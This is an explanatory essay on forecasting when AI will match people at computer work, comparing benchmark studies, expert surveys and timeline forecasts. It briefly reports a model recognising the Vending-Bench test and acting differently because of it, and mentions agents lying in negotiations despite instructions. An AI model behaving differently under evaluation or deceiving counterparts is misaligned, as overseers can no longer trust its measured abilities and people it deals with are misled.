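The strongest models can be especially unsuitable for live use. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to start answering in the tests that gave it the top score on a general index. That delay might be acceptable for programming, but it is too long for a video call.

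Robot control has recently improved faster than its score in the table suggests. RoboDojo tests AI control of two robot arms. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the simulated version, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model on some of the robot tasks it could do. A shortage of robot data may therefore matter less than it seemed, because general models can apply what they learned elsewhere.

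However, the simulation can pause while the model computes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that a model needed an average of 55 minutes of computing for RoboDojo's tasks, which involve 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement. In one test on a real robot, AI took about 100 times as long as a person. RoboDojo is good evidence that AI is getting better at deciding how a robot should move, but it doesn't show that AI can do so at working speed.

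GPT-6 Astra's reported scores on RoboDojo range from 22% to 85%, depending on its tools, guidance and the number of actions it could take.

Better general ability doesn't always help in dealing with other people either. In Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Fable 5.2 did poorly and was worse at negotiating, paying 40% more for its stock. The model recognised the test, suspected that suppliers were traps, and avoided the large orders that earn discounts. The result may therefore reflect its behaviour in tests more than its bargaining ability.

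### Crashing waves or a rising tide?

If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a better model can suddenly complete tasks that were slightly too long for its predecessor. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), from MIT FutureTech, call this a crashing wave in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They contrast it with a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually at short and long tasks together. They looked for both patterns in a much wider range of work than METR had studied.

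The study used GPT-4 to select O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, including all the information needed to complete them. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers of no more than 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation judged the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 O*NET tasks and more than 60,000 judgements.

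An answer passed if the worker thought a manager would accept it without changes. Overall, 60% passed, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

AI's success rate falls less steeply with task length in the MIT data than in METR's. If a task on which AI succeeds 60% of the time becomes ten times as long, the success rate falls to about 53% in the MIT data. When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data, they found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the rate to about 34%.

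| | METR's original software study | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly software, done by an agent with tools | Many occupations, with one written answer |
| Human time | Mostly measured | Estimated by the person judging |
| Judge | Usually a program | A worker in the occupation |
| Pass | A correct result, or a score based on human performance | A manager would accept it without changes |

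The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and across most occupational groups. If the trend continues, AI will produce an acceptable answer 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this an upper bound because progress may slow.

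### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies disagree about how quickly success falls with task length, but they measure such different things that both could be right.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their slope is flatter than METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Workers' time estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. The researchers think the main reason may be that METR's tasks are more like puzzles with a definite answer.

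The task design could also flatten the slope. A market analysis might take a worker two days because the figures are hard to find, but the AI received the necessary information in the question. The judges also had no finished product to test. A flaw that would ruin a two-day project might not be visible in a 700-word answer, so the judges could wrongly pass more answers on longer tasks.

Task length has such a weak effect on success in the MIT study that a time horizon is not a useful summary. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.08, well below METR's cut-off of 1.28. Feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months in the study, but because success barely falls as tasks get longer, a small rise in the success rate produces a huge rise in feasible length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

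The results by occupation almost reverse the order in the table of five features:

| Group of occupations | Closest category | Acceptable answers | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Remaining office work | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | Negotiation, in part | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Arts, design and media | Content creation | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Management | Remaining office work | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
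| Computer and mathematical | Programming | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |

Computer jobs had much longer tasks than office support jobs. If their tasks had been as short, their success rate would have been about 61%, judging by how success changed with task length within computer jobs. That would close more than half of the gap between the two groups.

The study's design also removed most of the obstacles that separate the categories. The tasks required no immediate replies, negotiation or physical handling, and the questions supplied the local knowledge. Programming lost its main advantage because the AI couldn't run its code and fix the errors. Without these differences, the groups in the table are within nine percentage points of each other. This suggests the obstacles matter more than the subject of the work. But it is also some evidence against the importance of training on checkable tasks, which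 should have given programming an advantage even in written answers.

Newer results also show very different skills improving together. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* reports that, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the failure rate fell by about half on simulated robot control and by more than a quarter on freelance projects, while the share of credit missed on screen tasks fell by about a third. These results only moderately support the idea that AI skills improve together, because Anthropic chose which scores to publish and Fable 5.2 did badly at running a vending machine.

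### A likely order

The order below counts AI as having matched people in a category when it does most of the work, measured in hours, at least as well as a professional who has the same briefing and little other context. The AI must also cost no more than the professional and need nobody to correct its work. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely the category is to come in exactly that place. A random guess at a category's place would be right about 17% of the time.

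| Place | Category | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming | 65% | AI passes most freelance design and video projects while still failing most real programming jobs that take a day |
| 2 | Content creation | 35% | Clients keep rejecting AI work after asking for changes |
| 3 | Negotiation | 25% | Agents continue to lie in many negotiations despite clear instructions not to |
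| 4 | Remaining office work | 30% | AI completes 90% of long screen tasks in full and performs well in a trial lasting months |
| 5 | Live calls | 35% | AI completes as many tasks by voice as in writing, and teams want to keep it in their meetings |
| 6 | Robot control | 60% | A general model matches practised remote operators on an unfamiliar robot at working speed |

Programming is likely to be matched first, mainly because agents can test their own work on both large and small projects. The strongest reason for doubt is that programming includes maintaining existing systems, where local knowledge matters more and AI has performed less well. Content creation could be matched sooner if clients mostly want short pieces that AI already makes well.

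Negotiation ranks above office work despite scoring lower on the five features. AI already bargains about as well as trained students when it has a full briefing, which the standard used here guarantees. Office work includes managing projects for months, and even the best agents still fail nearly half of the screen tasks that take a person an hour or two. However, a few serious errors could keep AI from matching people at negotiation long after its average deal is better than theirs.

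Live calls and robot control both require quick reactions, but voice systems have far more recordings to learn from and can't break anything. Robot control could still be matched sooner than this suggests, because AI should be compared with a person steering the robot remotely. AI has already matched such operators at folding T-shirts. If a week's practice would improve their performance only a little, AI may be much closer to matching people at robot control than its slow work in factories suggests.

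## How do forecasts for the categories add up to one date?

AI will match people at every computer task only when it matches them in the last category, so the overall date can be much later than the dates for most categories. It is also only as reliable as the forecasts for each category. Experts have been moderately good at forecasting when AI would manage tasks they expected within ten years, and much worse for tasks they thought were decades away.

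### What experts expected in 2016

In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers took a survey about future AI. It included the 32 tasks described earlier, and each task went to between 24 and 52 of the researchers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) averaged the answers to estimate the year by which each task had a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Task | Even chance by | What had happened by late 2026 |
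|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Probably late. Robots can fold laundry in unfamiliar homes, but they are usually much slower than people. |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Probably late. In March 2026, the best voice system completed about half the tasks in a customer service test. |
| Write clear code for a simple sorting algorithm | 2024 | Early, by about 2021. |
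| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early, by about 2023. |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | Unclear. Listeners often mistake AI songs for human ones, but those tests did not imitate one artist. |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | No clear case yet. |
| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Almost certainly decades early. AI got full marks in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. |
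| Routinely prove new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | Decades early for the proofs, less clearly so for choosing the theorems. |

Four of these tasks had forecast dates of 2026 or earlier. AI did two of them early and is probably late on the other two, about what we should expect if AI had a 50% chance of doing each task by its date. The distant dates were much less accurate. By August 2026, AI had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026).

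The researchers also misjudged which kinds of work would be automated first. They expected AI to be able to replace retail salespeople by about 2031, but thought replacing AI researchers would take another 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. A larger survey in 2023 produced a similar result. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. "Computer and mathematical" jobs, which include AI research, were the most common kind of answer, with 91 mentions, compared with 49 for management. One possible reason is that people find it easier to think of obstacles in work they know well.

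### Ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions in Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five areas, Cotra chose one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, Cotra checked how they were doing:

| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
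|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute story from one paragraph | Not quite met | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
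| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a choose-your-own-adventure game | Probably met | Make an excellent visual novel or a ten-hour text adventure | Clearly not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Arguably met |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the easier predictions and one of the harder ones should come true by the end of December. By mid-August, two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones had come true. Ten predictions are too few to conclude much more than that the probabilities were reasonable.

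Cotra had trouble scoring some of the predictions. On mathematics, several people doubted that AI could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper, so Cotra counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit". The birthday party was harder to judge because AI seemed to have every skill it required, but Cotra could find no example of AI organising one from start to finish. Success at the parts of a job therefore does not show that AI can do the whole job.

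Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. This may overstate progress in general, because Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Another of Cotra's January forecasts was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and put the 80th percentile at around 40 hours. METR's November results suggest a time horizon of about a working week, close to Cotra's 80th percentile. The previous year, Cotra had made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

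Other forecasters were also too cautious about 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Both groups expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

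### From five chances to one

Suppose that, by some future year, AI has a 95% chance of having matched people at programming, 80% at negotiation, 50% at robot control, 70% at live calls and 75% at content creation. These numbers are only illustrative. If the categories are independent, the chance that AI has matched people at all five is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.20

The chance that exactly one category is missing is about 41%, so the chance of at least four is about 61%.

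Now suppose the categories are as closely correlated as possible, so that whenever AI has matched people at robot control, the least likely category, it has also matched them at the other four. The chance of all five is then 50%, the same as for robot control alone, and it can never be higher than that. The chance of at least four is 70%, the second-lowest figure on the list.

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. One way to model it is to assume that general AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the categories are otherwise independent. The average chance for each category is the same as before:

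| Category | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Negotiation | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Robot control | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Live calls | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Content creation | 97% | 53% | 75% |
| **All five** | **77%** | **2%** | **39%** |

The chance of all five is now nearly twice as high as it would be if the categories were independent, although no individual category has become more likely. The chance of at least four stays close to the same, at 59%.

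Whether the claim covers "every" category or "nearly every" one can matter even more. If the categories are independent, allowing one to be missing raises the chance from 20% to 61%. Two forecasters could agree on every category's forecast and still give very different dates if only one of them would accept an AI that can't control robots.

Adding the sixth category, remaining office work, at 60% lowers the chance of matching all six to 12% if the categories are independent. If they are fully linked, the chance stays at 50%, because robot control is still the least likely.

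If live calls and robot control each have an even chance of being matched by 2035, and the two are independent, the chance that both will have been matched by then is only 25%. With six equally likely, independent categories, each would need about an 89% chance of being matched by a given year for there to be an even chance that all six are. The even-chance date for all the categories together can therefore be years later than the even-chance date for any one of them.

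Subtracting the median dates of successive milestones can also give a misleading estimate of the time between them. In Redwood Research's spring 2026 forecast, Ryan Greenblatt's median date for AI that beats top experts was about 3.5 years later than the median for an earlier milestone in automating AI research. But Greenblatt's median for the time between the two, assuming the first comes before 2035, was only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up, pushing back the later milestone's median. The second milestone is also likely to follow more quickly if the first comes early.

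### What links the categories

The categories tend to advance together because they rely largely on the same general models, which may be why Claude Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor in several of them at once. Shared problems, such as a chip shortage or a government limit on AI development, could also delay several categories together.

AI research also links the categories, because AI that matches people at programming can help build better models, which may then improve at negotiation and robot control. A forecaster should therefore expect the other skills sooner if AI succeeds at programming early, and later if programming is long delayed.

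It is unclear how strong this effect is. One survey of Anthropic staff suggested that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and another seven months later suggested 4 times. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Greenblatt points out that much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try, so a company that automated only its easily checked software work would soon be held back by these.

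Other obstacles, such as clumsy robot hands or unrecorded local knowledge, affect only some categories. A change that improves performance in one category can even make it worse in another. Longer thinking, for example, can improve a model's programming but makes it too slow for a phone call.

Forecasters seem to expect AI's progress in computer work and physical work to be fairly strongly linked. Greenblatt's median date for AI becoming more valuable than people in AI research is early 2031. The median for AI becoming more valuable than people both in winning wars and across the industries that support AI, including mining and manufacturing, is late 2034. Cotra's medians for similar milestones are early 2030 and mid-2032. These gaps are short given that the later milestone includes building and running factories, probably because both forecasters expect AI to speed up the development of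 robots.

### How a list changes people's estimates

In experiments described in *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description lists the alternatives. For example, people rate death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" as more likely than death from "a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing.

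Splitting computer work into categories could therefore bias a forecast in either direction. Someone who reads a list of ways AI could fall short, such as clumsy robots, awkward calls and dishonest negotiators, may become too confident that it will, while a list of ways it could succeed may have the opposite effect. The size and direction of the bias also depend on which examples are listed. In some later experiments, listing an atypical example made the event seem less likely.

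One way to check for this bias is to ask a forecaster how likely each of the six categories is to be the last one matched. Only one can be last, so the answers should add up to 100%. *Support Theory* predicts that they will often add up to more.

The surveys of AI researchers contain a much larger inconsistency. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group's combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

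Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before they gave a date for all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs and named one that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.
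- Some may have answered when employers would actually replace people, although the question asked only when machines would be able to do the work.

The last mistake appears even in a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The review describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment, although the survey had told people to ignore deployment.

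The way the question asked about dates also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the probability that AI would be able to do every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

Researchers also don't seem to calculate their date for AI doing every task from their dates for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the forecast for when it could do every occupation moved earlier by 48.

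### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting can also make an event look too unlikely if a forecaster multiplies the chances of the parts incorrectly. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who doubted that Donald Trump would win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best about a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination.

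Yudkowsky's main objection, which jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes, is that each probability has to assume that all the earlier stages have gone well. A candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than expected and should have a better than even chance in the fifth. For three events, the correct calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

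This formula is always true, so multiplying is valid, but the later terms are hard to estimate. *The multiple stage fallacy* argues that people adjust their estimates too little when they imagine earlier successes, and would adjust them more after seeing those successes. They may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

Reluctance to give very high probabilities makes the problem worse. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step process at most an 11% chance, even if most of the steps are nearly certain.

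*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake, in which a forecaster makes something look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. If the forecaster gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works comes out at 65%. If the true chance for each route is 3%, the combined chance is only 26%.

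These warnings don't show that any particular low forecast is wrong. Trump's nomination surprised many people, and Silver's overall estimate might have been reasonable before the voting, even if the chances for the last stages were too low. To show that a forecast is too low, a critic has to identify a stage whose probability is wrong or a stage that AI could skip.

### A forecast of 0.4%

A 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, shows how much such a calculation depends on its assumptions. The essay's standard is higher than matching people at computer tasks, because AI has to be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at low cost. Three of its steps are:

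1. Researchers find algorithms that can learn nearly any human task: 60%.
2. AI can learn those tasks quickly enough, without years of trial and error in the real world: 40%.
3. Running the AI costs no more than $25 an hour for work that a person could do: 16%.

Multiplying these gives 3.8%. The remaining steps, such as making enough chips and avoiding events that would derail progress, lower the total to 0.4%.

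A commenter on the essay objected that it treated too many steps as separate requirements. Better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, for example, so AI might not need to do well on both. The commenter compared this with adding up five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but someone who assumed all five had to be above average would put it at only 3%.

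The commenter also suggested that AI could learn to do research and then speed up work on robots, without first having to learn every physical job through slow practice.

One of the essay's two writers replied that they had not made the basic multiplication error, because each probability already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. In another exchange about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the writer said that the 46% chance of making enough chips would have been much lower without that assumption. The writer also defended the claim that physical skills are slow to learn, pointing out that self-driving cars had taken longer than teenagers to learn to drive, despite billions of dollars of investment. Mistakes on real roads are expensive, and simulations leave things out.

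The reply answers the objection that the essay simply multiplies probabilities, but it doesn't show that the writers adjusted their later estimates enough. If researchers find algorithms that can learn nearly any task, AI is probably progressing quickly, and low running costs should be much more likely than they seemed in 2023. The essay's 16% estimate for low running costs includes little of that increase.

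Raising the three probabilities above to 90%, 80% and 80% multiplies the overall probability by 15, but only brings it to about 6%, because the remaining steps together have a chance of about 10%. Anyone who expects this kind of AI by 2043 therefore has to disagree with some of those estimates as well.

### Current forecasts of the whole

Current forecasts range from the next few months to the second half of the century, partly because they are about different events. The earliest dates are often for programming or AI research rather than for all computer work.

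The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
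|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do remote work | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | An AI company would rather lose everyone in AI research than go back to 2020's AI | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens by then |
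| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closest to the claim that AI can do every computer task, though it probably leaves out robot control. To meet it, AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AI is compared with how well people performed in 2025, so the standard can't rise as workers improve.

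The institute's dates assume that this kind of AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Combining this with the median date of 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The forecast is for the year in which most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

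The AI Futures Project's simplest method shows how a forecast for one category works. It starts with how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's estimate in summer 2026 was 2 times, and the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times. The method assumes that the improvement over working without AI, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

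log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. If engineers are now only 1.2 times as fast, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 33 months, or spring 2029. The starting estimate is very uncertain, but it changes the date by only about a year. The assumption that the speed-up will keep growing at the same rate matters much more.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which the project considers mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the estimates for all three methods and put them into the same larger model. They acknowledge that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Brendan, another of the project's forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an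 Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so the dates would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

Forecasts have changed quickly. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) compares several well-known forecasters. All but one of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A date that moves by a year or more within a few months is not very precise, though moving it may be a sensible response to new results.

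There is also little evidence about which forecasters are the most reliable. Sarma and colleagues point out that few AGI forecasts have reached the date when they can be checked, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and study the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Anthropic's forecast will be one of the first that people can check. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held a similar view. Amodei had also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but Greenblatt believed this had not come true.

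In Greenblatt's sketch of how Anthropic's main forecast could come true, AI would fully or almost fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and all of AI research by February 2027. OpenAI's agents were still far short of that in October, and Anthropic's internal models would have to be vastly better than those agents to keep to that schedule.
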